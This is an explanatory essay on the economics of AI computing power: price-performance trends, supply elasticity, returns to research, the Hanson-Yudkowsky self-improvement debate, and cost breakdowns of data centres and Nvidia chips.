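# How much computing power money can buy: the cost of compute as spending and research grow

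## What it means to buy computing power

Compute is computation treated as a resource that firms produce, sell and sometimes run short of, like steel or electricity. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers, and rate a machine by how many it performs per second (FLOP/s). People who study the supply of compute want to know how much an additional dollar buys, whether producing more raises or lowers the cost per unit, and whether research reduces that cost. Developers have made AI systems more capable in large part by training and running them on more compute, so forecasting AI progress partly requires forecasting how much compute developers can afford. If AI systems take over some of the research that improves chips, the returns to that research will also affect whether AI progress speeds itself up.

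The most direct way to buy compute is to buy chips. A fab, a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers, produces the AI processor, and another plant mounts it beside high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory chips that feed it data. The buyer gets a certain speed, measured in FLOP/s, and the total number of operations depends on how long the chip stays in service and how much of that time it is busy. Other buyers rent machines by the hour from a cloud company, at a rate that includes electricity, cooling and repairs. The largest buyers commission whole data centres, paying for land, buildings, networking and a power connection as well as chips. Accountants record purchases of chips and data centres as capital expenditure (capex), meaning spending on long-lived assets, and rent as a running cost. Adding an AI developer's rent to its cloud provider's capex therefore counts some machines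 twice.

How much computation a dollar appears to buy depends on whether the chip is bought or rented. Suppose, with invented round numbers, that a chip costs $30,000, runs at 10^15 FLOP/s, does useful work 40% of the time and lasts four years. Over its life it performs about 5 × 10^22 operations, or 1.7 × 10^18 per dollar of its price. If the same chip rents for $2 an hour and the renter keeps it equally busy, a dollar buys 7 × 10^17 operations, less than half as many. The difference pays for power, the building, staff, unrented hours and the owner's profit. Most historical records use price-performance, which is computing speed per dollar of hardware, adjusted for inflation. It excludes electricity and the other costs of running the chip.

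### Spending times compute per dollar

However the purchase is made up, one identity holds:

compute bought = spending × compute per dollar.

Growth factors multiply in the same way. If spending grows 1.8 times a year and price-performance 1.5 times, the compute a buyer gets grows 2.7 times a year. After five years at these rates, spending is 19 times higher, price-performance 7.6 times and compute about 143 times, a little over two orders of magnitude (factors of ten). On a logarithmic scale, where growth factors add, spending accounts for 59% of that growth and price-performance for 41%.

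These numbers are hypothetical, but the split between the two factors matters for any real forecast because they have different limits. A budget of $100 billion that grew 1.8 times a year would reach about $36 trillion after ten years, more than the annual output of the United States. Spending growth has to slow at some point, and after that a larger share of any further growth in computing power has to come from cheaper compute.

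The identity is true by definition, so it explains nothing and does not show whether spending and price-performance affect each other. They probably do. If new money lets sellers charge 20% more than they otherwise would, price-performance grows by a factor of only 1.25 in the year instead of 1.5, and compute by 2.25 instead of 2.7. Over a longer period, more spending may instead improve price-performance, because chip revenue pays for new fabs and research. A forecaster who multiplies a spending trend by a price-performance trend assumes, often without saying so, that neither affects the other.

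### What "returns" can mean

Much confusion in this field comes from using the word "returns" for the answers to three different questions. The first is how much computing power an extra dollar buys today, with existing technology and factories. The second is whether larger production volume lowers unit cost over the years, and the third is whether more research lowers it. Returns can be diminishing in one of these senses and increasing in another.

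A small customer who spends twice as much today gets twice as many chips at the going price. When all buyers spend more at once, they bid against each other for the output of the same fabs, and nobody can build a new fab in a few months. Economists describe this with a short-run supply curve, which gives the quantity that producers will sell at each price while their factories stay fixed. The elasticity of supply is the percentage by which the quantity supplied rises when the price rises by 1%. With an elasticity of 0.5, producers sell roughly 5% more chips when the price rises by 10%.

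A simple curve with constant elasticity ε has the form

Q = A × P^ε,

where Q is quantity, P is price and A stands for the state of technology and the number of factories. Total spending S equals P × Q. Substituting one equation into the other shows that, for fixed A, quantity grows as S raised to the power ε/(1 + ε). That exponent is below one for every finite elasticity, so a doubling of spending always buys less than a doubling of compute. The table gives the result for several elasticities.

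| Elasticity of supply | Compute after total spending doubles | Price after total spending doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (factories full) | × 1.00 | × 2.00 |
| 0.5 | × 1.26 | × 1.59 |
| 1 | × 1.41 | × 1.41 |
| 4 | × 1.74 | × 1.15 |
| Unlimited | × 2.00 | × 1.00 |

The elasticity of a real supply curve varies along the curve. The curve tends to be fairly flat while factories have idle machines and to steepen as they approach full capacity. Sellers may also hold the price and make customers wait, in which case the shortage appears in delivery dates but not in price records.

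Over several years, firms can build chip factories and add lines for advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory chips into one unit. The long-run supply curve shows how much the industry would sell at each price once it has had time to expand in this way. It is normally flatter than the short-run curve and can slope downward if producing more makes each unit cheaper.

Higher production volume can lower unit cost in two ways. The first is economies of scale, where average cost falls because a firm produces more per period, for instance by spreading a fixed cost over more units. If designing a chip costs $1 billion and each copy costs $5,000 to make, a run of 100,000 copies costs $15,000 apiece and a run of a million costs $6,000. The second is learning, where cost falls as experience accumulates. Under Wright's law, unit cost falls by a constant percentage, the learning rate,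 each time cumulative production doubles. At a learning rate of 20%, a unit that costs $10,000 today costs $8,000 after one doubling and $6,400 after two. A firm whose output shrinks loses the savings from scale but should keep most of what it has learned.

Learning has the opposite effect to the short-run curve. If price follows cost and the learning rate is 20%, doubling buyers' total spending to date multiplies the total units they have bought to date by about 2.8. Spending then has increasing returns because later units are cheaper than earlier ones.

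The returns to research, written r, are the number of times a technology's performance doubles when cumulative research input doubles once. If r = 3, doubling all the research ever done on chips makes them eight times as good per dollar. If r = 0.5, cumulative research has to quadruple for performance to double. Performance therefore grows as cumulative research raised to the power r. Returns are increasing in this proportional sense when r is above one, but each doubling of performance still takes more research than the last. At r = 1, for example, the next doubling takes as much research as has been done so far.

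The supply curve shows how these effects combine. If the elasticity is 0.5 and total spending doubles, in the first year buyers get 1.26 times as much compute and pay 59% more per unit. If new fabs and better designs then raise A fourfold over the following years while spending stays at its doubled level, the price falls to 0.63 of its original level and buyers get 3.2 times the original quantity. Returns to spending therefore appear sharply diminishing when measured over the first year alone, but increasing when measured over the whole period.

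The second observer has the harder job, because A might have risen fourfold anyway through research that was already under way. Only the part of the rise that the extra spending caused counts as a return on that spending. Cumulative production and research budgets have grown together for decades, so it is hard to attribute a fall in price to either one, or to the passage of time.

### Where the question came from

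Interest in r among people who forecast AI goes back to an argument about self-improving machines. In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated in a long series of blog posts whether an AI could raise its own capabilities very quickly. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) is a book that collects the exchange. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013), a technical report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, recast the dispute as a question about returns, asking how much further an AI could improve if it invested computing power or better algorithms in improving its own thinking.

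Yudkowsky borrowed a quantity from nuclear physics, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces in a pile of uranium. If that number is below one, the reaction dies out. If it is slightly above one, the reaction grows steadily, and if it is far above one, the reaction explodes. Yudkowsky sketched a scenario for each case. In the scenario for a number below one, faster chips accomplish so little more than their predecessors that Intel, then the leading maker of processors, has too little incentive to build new factories. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, then fails partly for lack of customers.

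Yudkowsky's evidence on what more hardware achieves was mixed. Giving a fixed chess program exponentially more computing power adds only linearly to its search depth and, it seems, to its playing strength. Better software can also make a program stronger. By his figures, the chess machine Deep Blue ran at 11.8 billion FLOP/s and had a rating of around 2,700, while a later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 at 2.4 billion FLOP/s. Forecasters now account for such software gains using effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it.

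The report makes one observation about the cost of making compute that anticipates most of the later work on r. Intel had put exponentially more researcher-hours and inflation-adjusted money into each generation of processors, but the processors' computing power had doubled faster than the investment. In the notation above, that means r is greater than one. Yudkowsky gave no growth rates, so the observation doesn't show how much greater. He also suspected that Intel might have adjusted its research budget to keep pace with what the industry expected of Moore's law. If so, the smoothness of the trend is evidence about Intel's targets, and only the spending record can show whether the work was getting harder.

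Yudkowsky also asked what would happen to Moore's law if the researchers changed. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had drawn the trend as a function of the calendar, continuing at the same pace past the point where a $1,000 computer matched a billion human brains. Yudkowsky objected that it "should be a function of the engineers", and that faster engineers ought to produce a faster trend. In his deliberately naive version, human researchers double computing speed in 18 months. If they then ran as software on the chips they design, the next doubling would take 9 months and the one after that 4.5, and speed would become infinite after a total of 36 months. With y for the thinking time that has elapsed and e^y for the speed of computers, the equation is dy/dt = e^y, and its solution, y = −ln(C − t), goes to infinity at the finite date C. Yudkowsky did not believe the numbers, and physical limits would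 stop the process well short of infinity, but he did believe the trend would bend upward.

The result depends heavily on what else speeds up. When Yudkowsky (2008) first set out the equation in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he supposed that the chip buyers, the investors and the rest of humanity also ran on the new chips, and that robots let the researchers do physical work quickly. He called this scenario unrealistic and used it for contrast with the ordinary case, in which engineers have computers on their desks. He guessed that giving Intel's engineers computers from ten years earlier would lengthen the doubling time from 18 months to 19, and that computers from ten years later would shorten it to 17.

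A former Intel employee disputed that guess in the comments on *Sustained Strong Recursion*. The commenter estimated that the time for a design cycle scales closely with computing power, and that machines from ten years ahead would run such cycles hundreds of times faster. But the commenter also said that the manufacturing process limits how many transistors fit on a chip, and that shrinking the chip's features takes physical experiments that faster computers can't speed up. These are one person's estimates, offered with many qualifications, but they suggest that a single r for "chip research" averages over activities that would respond very differently to cheap computation.

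Hanson objected to the method. He called the model "extremely stark" and pointed out that it omits what even the simplest standard growth models include. According to Kaj Sotala's summary of the dispute in Hanson and Yudkowsky's book, Hanson wanted to reason from economic models that had already worked on familiar cases, and he had treated Moore's law this way, as a case of learning by doing, in which productivity rises with practice. Economies are full of loops in which one kind of growth feeds another. For example, a larger population produces more inventors, and cheaper transport allows larger factories. Such loops have not generally made growth accelerate. Yudkowsky answered that these models had only described unmodified human brains, and that a relationship measured under one set of conditions can fail when those conditions change.

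Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed partly about what counts as research input, which every estimate of r has to define. Hanson's standard for a simple model was a single quantity of labour that combined the number of workers, their hours, their training and how fast they think. Yudkowsky thought these were not interchangeable, because a hundred times as many people do far less than the same people working a hundred times as long. The historical record provides little evidence on this, since research grew by adding people and money while human brains stayed the same. An r measured from budgets and headcounts describes that kind of growth, and applying it to faster or better researchers requires a further assumption.

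They also differed over how much one group could gain from improving its own tools. Hanson's example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse and hypertext in 1968 and meant to use each improvement to make the next. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky conceded much of this. If a group creates 1% of the progress it uses and becomes 50% more productive, he replied, that progress speeds up by only 0.5%. Chip-making seems a clear example, since it relies on a long chain of specialised suppliers and most of the progress any one firm uses comes from outside it.

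Although Yudkowsky was interested in Moore's law, he gave hardware a small part in his forecast. He ranked investments by how soon they produce returns. An AI that rewrites its own code might gain within hours, a chip factory takes years, and buying processor time falls in between. An investment that returns 0.1% every hour, reinvested for a year, grows more than 6,000-fold, which beats one that returns 100-fold at the end of the year. He also denied that hardware trends could predict when AI would arrive. The roboticist Hans Moravec thought that 100 trillion operations per second would match a human brain. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, several years earlier than he had predicted, without producing human-level AI.

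The ranking depends on whether an AI can keep improving its code that fast for long enough, which was the point in dispute. If improvement takes years instead of weeks, there is time for new fabs to open and for research to produce better chips, so the supply of hardware matters to the forecast again.

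## Price records: what a dollar has bought

Price-performance has a long record because sellers publish the rated speed of a chip and analysts can usually find out roughly what buyers paid for it. The economist William Nordhaus traced the cost of computing over two centuries, back to arithmetic done by hand. According to a 2022 study by the research institute Epoch AI, he estimated in 2001 that the number of instructions per second a dollar buys doubles every 1.6 years for machines built on general-purpose processors, or grows about 54% a year.

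Most AI runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first made for video games that also suit the arithmetic of neural networks. Epoch AI merged two datasets into one covering 470 GPUs that AMD, Intel and Nvidia released between 2006 and 2021, and fitted a trend to their speed per dollar. Speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, or grew about 33% a year. That is slower than Moore's law, if that is taken to mean a doubling every two years, and much slower than the 25-fold improvement every five years that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had claimed for GPUs.

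Narrower groups of GPUs improved at different rates. Price-performance doubled every 2.07 years among 26 GPUs that researchers had used to train well-known machine-learning systems, but only every 2.95 years among the GPUs with the highest speed per dollar in each month. The difference between the machine-learning GPUs and the whole set could be chance. Epoch AI also suspected that part of it arose because laboratories spent more over time on getting the best processors, which would make the processors they used improve faster than processors in general.

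### What buyers got from 2023 to 2025

Epoch AI's 2026 study measures what customers took home. It covers 24 AI chips, including Nvidia's processors and those that Google and Amazon design for their own data centres, in each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. For each quarter the formula is

performance per dollar = Σ (speed × units sold) ÷ Σ (price × units sold),

where Σ means a sum over all the chips. The result is an average of each chip's performance per dollar, weighted by its share of the quarter's spending. In the last quarter of 2024, for example, buyers spent $38.5 billion. Take an H100, Nvidia's main AI chip at the time, at its 2025 price as 1. Half of the money went to the H100 and its close relative the H200, at 0.90. A fifth went to the GB200, from Nvidia's new Blackwell generation, at 1.72, and a tenth to the H20, a slowed-down chip that Nvidia made for China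 to comply with American export rules, at 0.32. With the remaining chips included, the average comes to 1.29.

The average grew 49% a year after inflation (90% interval: 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years. It grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell. According to the table's spending figures, Blackwell chips made up 20% of spending in the last quarter of 2024, 47% in the next quarter and 79% by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated in November, still gives 49% as the current rate.

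The flat stretch partly reflects how Nvidia priced the H100. Patel and Nishball (2024), in *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis*, judged that the H100 was a poor improvement on its predecessor, the A100, per dollar of full cost, because the price had risen so much. In Epoch AI's table, the H100 initially provides only about 27% more computing power than the A100 per dollar of purchase price.

A single growth rate only roughly summarizes a curve with one bend in it. Growth is about 40% a year when calculated from the first and last quarters alone, and 49% when a line is fitted through all twelve. Only one changeover between generations in this period was large enough to move the average much, so the data can't show how often such changeovers happen.

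Comparisons of individual chips give lower rates. *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) reports the rate in its title, and another Epoch AI estimate is 37%. When Epoch AI compares leading chips, it counts each chip once, at its release date, regardless of how many are sold. It divides the price of an eight-GPU server by eight and adjusts for inflation with a producer price index for the data industry. The sales-weighted study uses the price of the card or module alone, adjusts for inflation with consumer prices, and counts a chip in every quarter in which it sells.

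Timing probably explains some of the gap. A sales-weighted average lags behind new releases and then catches up, and the years 2023 to 2025 include a period of catching up. But timing can't explain all of it. By the 2026 study's measure, Nvidia's GB300 offers about 37 times the performance per dollar of the P100 from 2016, which is also about 49% a year over nine years. The definitions of speed and price must therefore matter too.

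### How much of the growth came from money

The table of quarterly spending in Epoch AI's study can also be used to split the growth in compute between spending and compute per dollar. The first row below comes from adding up the quarters. The gains in performance per dollar are from the study, and the remaining figures are calculated from these.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on chips (billions of 2025 dollars) | 38.9 | 120.3 | 196.0 |
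| Growth in spending | | × 3.10 | × 1.63 |
| Growth in performance per dollar | | × 1.23 | × 1.91 |
| Growth in compute bought | | × 3.81 | × 3.11 |
| Share of growth due to spending | | 85% | 43% |

On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounted for about 85% of the growth in compute in 2024 (ln 3.10 ÷ ln 3.81, or 1.13 ÷ 1.34). Compute grew at a similar pace in 2025, but more than half of that growth came from better performance per dollar. Over the two years together, spending grew fivefold and performance per dollar 2.4-fold, so spending accounted for 65% of the growth.

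All of the growth in computing power bought during 2023 came from higher spending. Buyers spent 4.1 times as much in the last quarter as in the first, while average performance per dollar fell from 0.92 to 0.89 on the scale where an H100 is 1. The share of spending that went to chips outside Nvidia's main line, many of them good value on paper, fell from almost a third at the start of the year to an eighth at the end, when nearly everyone was buying H100s.

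These shares depend somewhat on the choice of dates. Comparing fourth quarters instead of whole years lowers the share of money in 2024 to 71%, since Blackwell had begun to sell by then, and leaves the 2025 share at 43%. The H20, made for the Chinese market, also affects the results. It accounted for about a tenth of all spending in 2024 and offered about a third of the H100's speed per dollar. Without the H20, performance per dollar rises by 33% in 2024 and 82% in 2025, instead of 23% and 91%. Part of the poor value in 2024 therefore came from trade policy.

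### What the purchase price leaves out

All of these series use peak speed, the rate a chip would reach if it never had to wait for data or instructions. Actual speed is lower and changes independently. SemiAnalysis' *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (2025) tracked H100s training a model the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. The chips ran at 34% of their peak speed in January 2024 and 54% by December. Better software alone produced this gain of nearly 60%. No price record shows it, and it was larger than the whole improvement in price-performance that Epoch AI reports for that year.

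Epoch AI counts a chip when the maker sells it, so some of the jump in 2025 represents capacity that buyers could not yet use fully, at least for training. In August 2025, SemiAnalysis reported that no one was yet running the largest training jobs on GB200 systems, which were unreliable and had immature software. By then, Blackwell chips, the generation used in these systems, accounted for more than half of all spending.

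Peak speed is a particularly poor guide to inference, the running of a trained model, because the chip often has to wait for data from memory. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* estimated that computing speed doubled every 2.3 years, but memory bandwidth, the rate at which data can reach the processor, doubled only every 4.1 years. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) proposed an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* applied the index to all AI chips sold to date. Their capacity to run AI agents, programs that work through long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while their peak speed grew 2.6-fold.

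This index is also a model. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on the study, the index rates one GB300 as equal to eight H200s, but a test with the language model Kimi K3 reached only about half of the GB300's calculated throughput. The estimate also assumes that each request adds about a thousand new tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) to a very long text already in memory.

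Number formats cause a different problem. A chip can multiply 16-bit numbers faster than 32-bit ones, and 8-bit numbers faster still. AI developers have moved to shorter numbers over the years. Epoch AI estimated, from limited data, that 16-bit arithmetic on specialised circuits runs about ten times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32-bit speed throughout, which keeps the series consistent but misses this gain. The sales-weighted study multiplies the number of operations per second by the number of bits in each. A chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long therefore gets the same score, even though it does twice as much useful work for a developer whose model works just as well with the shorter numbers.

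The choice of number format can change the trend considerably. In a 2019 estimate, one of several that Epoch AI collected in 2022, price-performance doubled every 4.4 years for 32-bit arithmetic and every 1.8 years for the fastest kind of 16-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI suspected that the 16-bit figure was based on too few chips (nine) and found no clear difference between the two formats in its own data.

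The purchase price of a card leaves out the server around it and the running costs, which can change how chips such as Nvidia's GB300 and GB200 compare. On Epoch AI's purchase prices, the GB300 offers 32% more peak performance per dollar. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance &amp; Perf per Dollar* uses full cost, which it estimates at $2.65 an hour for the GB300 and $2.21 for the GB200. The GB300 has at most 1.5 times the GB200's rated speed or memory bandwidth, so at those costs it should do no more than 25% more work per dollar. But when SemiAnalysis ran a large language model on both, the GB300 did 2.31 times as much work per dollar in the best setting tested. SemiAnalysis attributes the difference to the GB300's larger memory, which allows the model to be spread over the chips more efficiently.

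Finally, the averages mix two kinds of price. Epoch AI prices Nvidia chips at what customers pay, including Nvidia's margin, but it prices the chips Google and Amazon design for their own use at what those companies pay their manufacturing partners. This makes the in-house chips look cheap. At the end of 2025, Google's TPU v6e scores 5.9 on the scale where the H100 is 1, compared with 2.3 for Nvidia's much newer GB300, but an outside customer could not have bought computing power at the TPU's price.

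The effect on the trend is modest because in-house chips were still a small part of the market. In 2025, the TPU v6e and Amazon's Trainium2 accounted for 7% of spending and 18% of the compute. Without them, that year's gain in performance per dollar falls from 91% to 81%. If in-house chips take a larger share, average performance per dollar will rise even if no chip gets cheaper to make.

### The price of a given AI performance

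The price of getting a question answered or a program repaired by a language model has fallen much faster than the price of compute. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) combined archived model prices with records of how many tokens each model used on three tests, focusing on the models that offered the best combinations of price and score. They estimated that between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), 11.7 on AIME (a mathematics competition) and 4.7 on SWE-bench Verified (software repairs). Overall, the cost fell by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 a year.

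The estimates are uncertain. The 90% interval for the science questions runs from 2.4 to 11.5, and the one for software repairs, based on 13 data points, includes the possibility of no decline in cost. The declines were much slower when the researchers included every model rather than only the best value at each time. They also counted the full cost of taking a test. Earlier work that tracked the price per token found declines of up to 1,000-fold a year, but newer models tend to use many more tokens for each answer.

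Gundlach and colleagues studied open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, to find out how much of the decline came from better technology. Many companies sell access to the same open model, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it. The cost of reaching a given score with these models fell 4.6-fold a year on the science questions and 4.7-fold on the mathematics. After dividing by the estimated fall in hardware prices, they were left with a factor of about 3 a year, which they attribute to better algorithms, broadly defined to include better training data.

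For hardware, they used a factor of 1.43 a year, which on a logarithmic scale accounts for 21% of the total decline on the science questions and 15% on the mathematics. That factor treats Rahman's 30% as a yearly fall in cost, but the title of his study describes it as a yearly rise in performance per dollar. With a 30% rise, the hardware share drops to 16% and 11%. With Epoch AI's newer rate of 49%, it becomes 24% and 16%. Hardware therefore accounts for between a tenth and a quarter of the fall.

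Better chips could account for a larger share of the decline. The study period overlaps with the arrival of Blackwell, when the performance per dollar of new chips was doubling each year. If companies had passed on all of that gain, it would explain about 40% of the decline on the science questions. That figure is probably too high, because model providers were still running many older chips. However, measured inference results suggest that peak speed understates the gain from the new ones.

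Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best-scoring model of the day on these tests rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, as the best models became larger and wrote longer chains of reasoning. Matching last year's performance costs a fraction of last year's price, but a developer trying to beat the current record needs more compute every year. That developer's costs depend on the price of compute, which has fallen more slowly than the price of a given level of performance.

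### Whether spending caused the fall

In 2024 spending tripled and the average dollar bought 23% more computing power. In 2025 spending grew more slowly and the average dollar bought 91% more. Supply lagging behind demand could explain this pattern, with a rush of buyers getting poor value at first and the industry then responding with better chips and more capacity. The figures are consistent with this explanation but are not a test of it.

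Epoch AI records a single price for most chips for as long as they sell. The H100 is an exception, with prices of $30,000 in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025. If buyers bid up the price of a scarce chip for six months, or its maker cut the price, the series would not change. Nearly all of its movement comes from buyers switching between chips. These data would therefore barely show a price rise caused by heavy demand, which is the effect that a short-run supply curve describes. Hourly rental prices would be a better place to look for it.

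The timing of Blackwell is also evidence against a simple link. Nvidia had announced the chips by April 2024, when Patel and Nishball analysed them, so the money buyers spent later that year and in 2025 can't have led Nvidia to design them. That money may well have paid for making the chips quickly and in large numbers, and the sales-weighted average depends on the number sold as well as the design. Purchases in 2023 might have influenced the design or the release date, but data on prices and quantities can't show whether they did.

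Better value may also lead to more spending, since a cloud company that can get 1.8 times as much computing speed per dollar from a new chip has a good reason to raise its budget. Or both may have a common cause. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, buyers wanted more compute and chip makers could expect large rewards for better products, so budgets would have grown and designs improved even if neither had affected the other.

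Price-performance grew 33% a year among GPUs from 2006 to 2021 and 49% a year in purchases from 2023 to 2025, but the difference may not reflect a real acceleration. The uncertainty ranges of the two estimates meet at about 36%, and the difference could come from the method alone. The older estimate measures 32-bit speed and weights every GPU equally, while the newer one weights AI chips by sales and adjusts for number format.

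Isolating the effect of spending would require budgets to change for a reason unrelated to the chips available, while the designs already under way stayed the same. The twelve quarters from 2023 to 2025 contain only one spending boom, which overlaps with the period's one major new generation of chips.

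## Cost breakdowns: where the money goes and what scale saves

Price records show what buyers paid for chips, but not what the chips cost to make or what buyers must spend on land, power and cooling before using them. Analysts estimate these costs by listing the parts of a chip or data centre, multiplying each quantity by its price and adding up the results.

### A dollar's route through a data centre

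Analysts usually quote the cost of a data centre per gigawatt (GW) of electrical capacity, because the power supply limits how many chips a site can run. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that a 1 GW AI campus costs about $41 billion and a 200-megawatt campus about $8.2 billion. Roughly two-thirds of the cost pays for computing equipment and one-third for real estate and power infrastructure.

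Other estimates run from $30 billion to $50 billion. The lowest is a Bloomberg scenario for a site near Abilene, Texas, described in Exame's *Chips, refrigeração e energia* (2026). The brokerage Bernstein estimated the cost of a site full of Nvidia's GB200 racks, according to Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a typical figure from a database of large American sites. Mujtaba's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports an estimate by the chairman of the server maker Foxconn for Vera Rubin, the Nvidia generation after Blackwell. The highest estimate is from Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, in Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia GTC Berlin Keynote*.

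| Estimate | Billions of dollars per GW | Share for computing equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg | 30 | 57% |
| Bernstein | 35 | 58% |
| Van Nieuwerburgh | 41 | about 67% |
| Epoch AI | 44 | 68% |
| Foxconn's chairman | up to 47 | 69% |
| Huang | 50 | not given |

Part of the spread comes from whether "a gigawatt" counts the power drawn by the servers alone or by the whole site. Epoch AI's $44 billion buys servers that draw 1 GW by themselves. Cooling and other overheads also need power, so a site that draws 1 GW in total holds fewer servers and typically costs closer to $30 billion.

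The cost of a gigawatt also depends on the choice of chip. Bernstein's figures imply about 5,900 racks per gigawatt, at $5.9 million each including a share of the building and power equipment. Foxconn's chairman expects only 3,557 Vera Rubin racks per gigawatt, at $9.1 million each for the rack alone. The newer racks draw more power and do more computing, so a gigawatt can become more expensive while compute becomes cheaper. Analysts also disagree about the cost of the same hardware. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) puts the full cost of installing a modern 72-GPU rack at about $4.5 million, a quarter less than Bernstein's figure.

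In Bernstein's breakdown, the most detailed, 39 cents of each dollar spent on the site goes to GPUs, 13 to networking, 3 to ordinary processors and a little over 1 to storage. Almost a third goes to mechanical and electrical systems, including 6 cents for generators and turbines, 5 for transformers, 4 for backup power supplies and 4 for cooling. That leaves about a tenth for the building and everything else. Nvidia keeps about 29 cents of the dollar as gross profit, its revenue minus the cost of making what it sells. The foundry that manufactures Nvidia's GPUs receives less than 3 cents in revenue for them.

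Electricity is a small part of the cost of owning such a site. In a model by Epoch AI, a site with 1 GW of servers costs $8.5 billion a year, including purchase costs spread over the life of the equipment and a charge for the capital tied up in it. The model's assumptions about power use and prices imply an electricity bill of about $0.6 billion a year, or 7% of the total. The lifespan of the servers matters far more. The site costs about $13 billion a year if they last three years and $7 billion if they last seven.

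### Inside one chip

Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* breaks down a single processor from Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

| Part of a B200 | Approximate cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | $2,900 | 45% |
| Advanced packaging | $1,100 | 17% |
| Losses from failed packages | $1,000 | 16% |
| Logic dies | $900 | 14% |
| Other parts and assembly | $500 | 8% |

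A B200 has two logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that makes them, charges $17,000 for a finished wafer. About 64 dies of this size fit on a wafer. If 60% of them work, the yield at the centre of Epoch AI's range, each good die costs about $440 and a pair costs a little under $900. The B200's 192 gigabytes of memory cost about $15 per gigabyte, or about $2,900 in total.

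TSMC then joins the dies and memory in one package. If the package fails its test, the working dies and memory inside are lost too. If one package in five fails, the losses add about $950 to the cost of each good chip, a quarter of what its dies and memory cost. Epoch AI doesn't know the true failure rate, and its estimates for this item range from $420 to $1,700. The total is more certain, since an analyst at the investment bank Raymond James independently estimated around $6,000, according to Tom's Hardware.

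A B200 sells for $30,000 to $40,000, about five or six times what it costs to make, so its gross margin is around 80%. Nvidia's overall margin is lower because it sells most of these chips inside servers and racks, whose other parts probably carry smaller margins. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026.

The cost of designing chips explains little of this gap. Nvidia's revenue in that quarter was $115.8 billion, and its operating expenses, which include research, sales and administration, were only $9.2 billion. After these and production costs, it kept 67 cents of each dollar of revenue as operating income. Even the $6,400 includes suppliers' profits, since Nvidia pays market prices for wafers and memory. Carpinelli and colleagues describe the main parts of the hardware industry as oligopolies, markets in which a few firms earn high margins,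 protected by large barriers to entry.

Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of production cost for AI chips designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon rose from 52% at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025. One reason is that newer chips carry more memory. Nvidia's B300, for example, has 288 gigabytes, compared with 141 in the H200. Total spending on components was about $52 billion in 2025, roughly a quarter of the $196 billion that buyers spent on AI chips that year, although the two figures cover slightly different sets of chips.

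### What a buyer saves by designing its own chip

Google and Amazon avoid Nvidia's margin by designing chips themselves and paying a partner to have them made. Bernstein puts the partner's margin at around 50%, compared with about 70% for Nvidia. A GPU that accounts for 39 cents of each dollar spent on a data centre costs 11.7 cents to make at Nvidia's margin, and would sell for 23.4 cents at the partner's. The buyer saves about 16 cents of each dollar, so the same budget pays for almost 19% more racks. The Investing.com article gives the capex saving as 19%, but the margins it quotes support only about 16%.

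In-house chips look much better value than this in Epoch AI's price records, which include Nvidia's margin and leave out the rest of the data centre. At the end of 2025, Google's TPU v6e offered 3.3 times as much peak performance per dollar as the GB200, and Amazon's Trainium2 offered 2.5 times as much. If the GB200 has the same 80% margin as the B200, it offers about 1.5 times the TPU's performance and twice Trainium2's per dollar of production cost. The TPU and Trainium2 costs include the partners' margins, so these last two ratios are probably too high. Even so, the in-house chips seem to owe much of their advantage to avoiding Nvidia's margin, and little to cheaper manufacturing.

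The savings from designing a chip have to cover the cost of the design. Suppose a company could design a chip equal to the B200, with the same production cost of $6,400. With a 50% margin for the partner, it would pay $12,800 instead of about $35,000, saving about $22,200 per chip. Huang has said that Nvidia spends more than $10 billion on its modern GPU architectures and designs. If the design cost $10 billion, the company would break even after about 450,000 chips, slightly more than the number in one of Bernstein's 1 GW sites. Only a few companies buy that many chips, but for them the design cost is not a serious obstacle.

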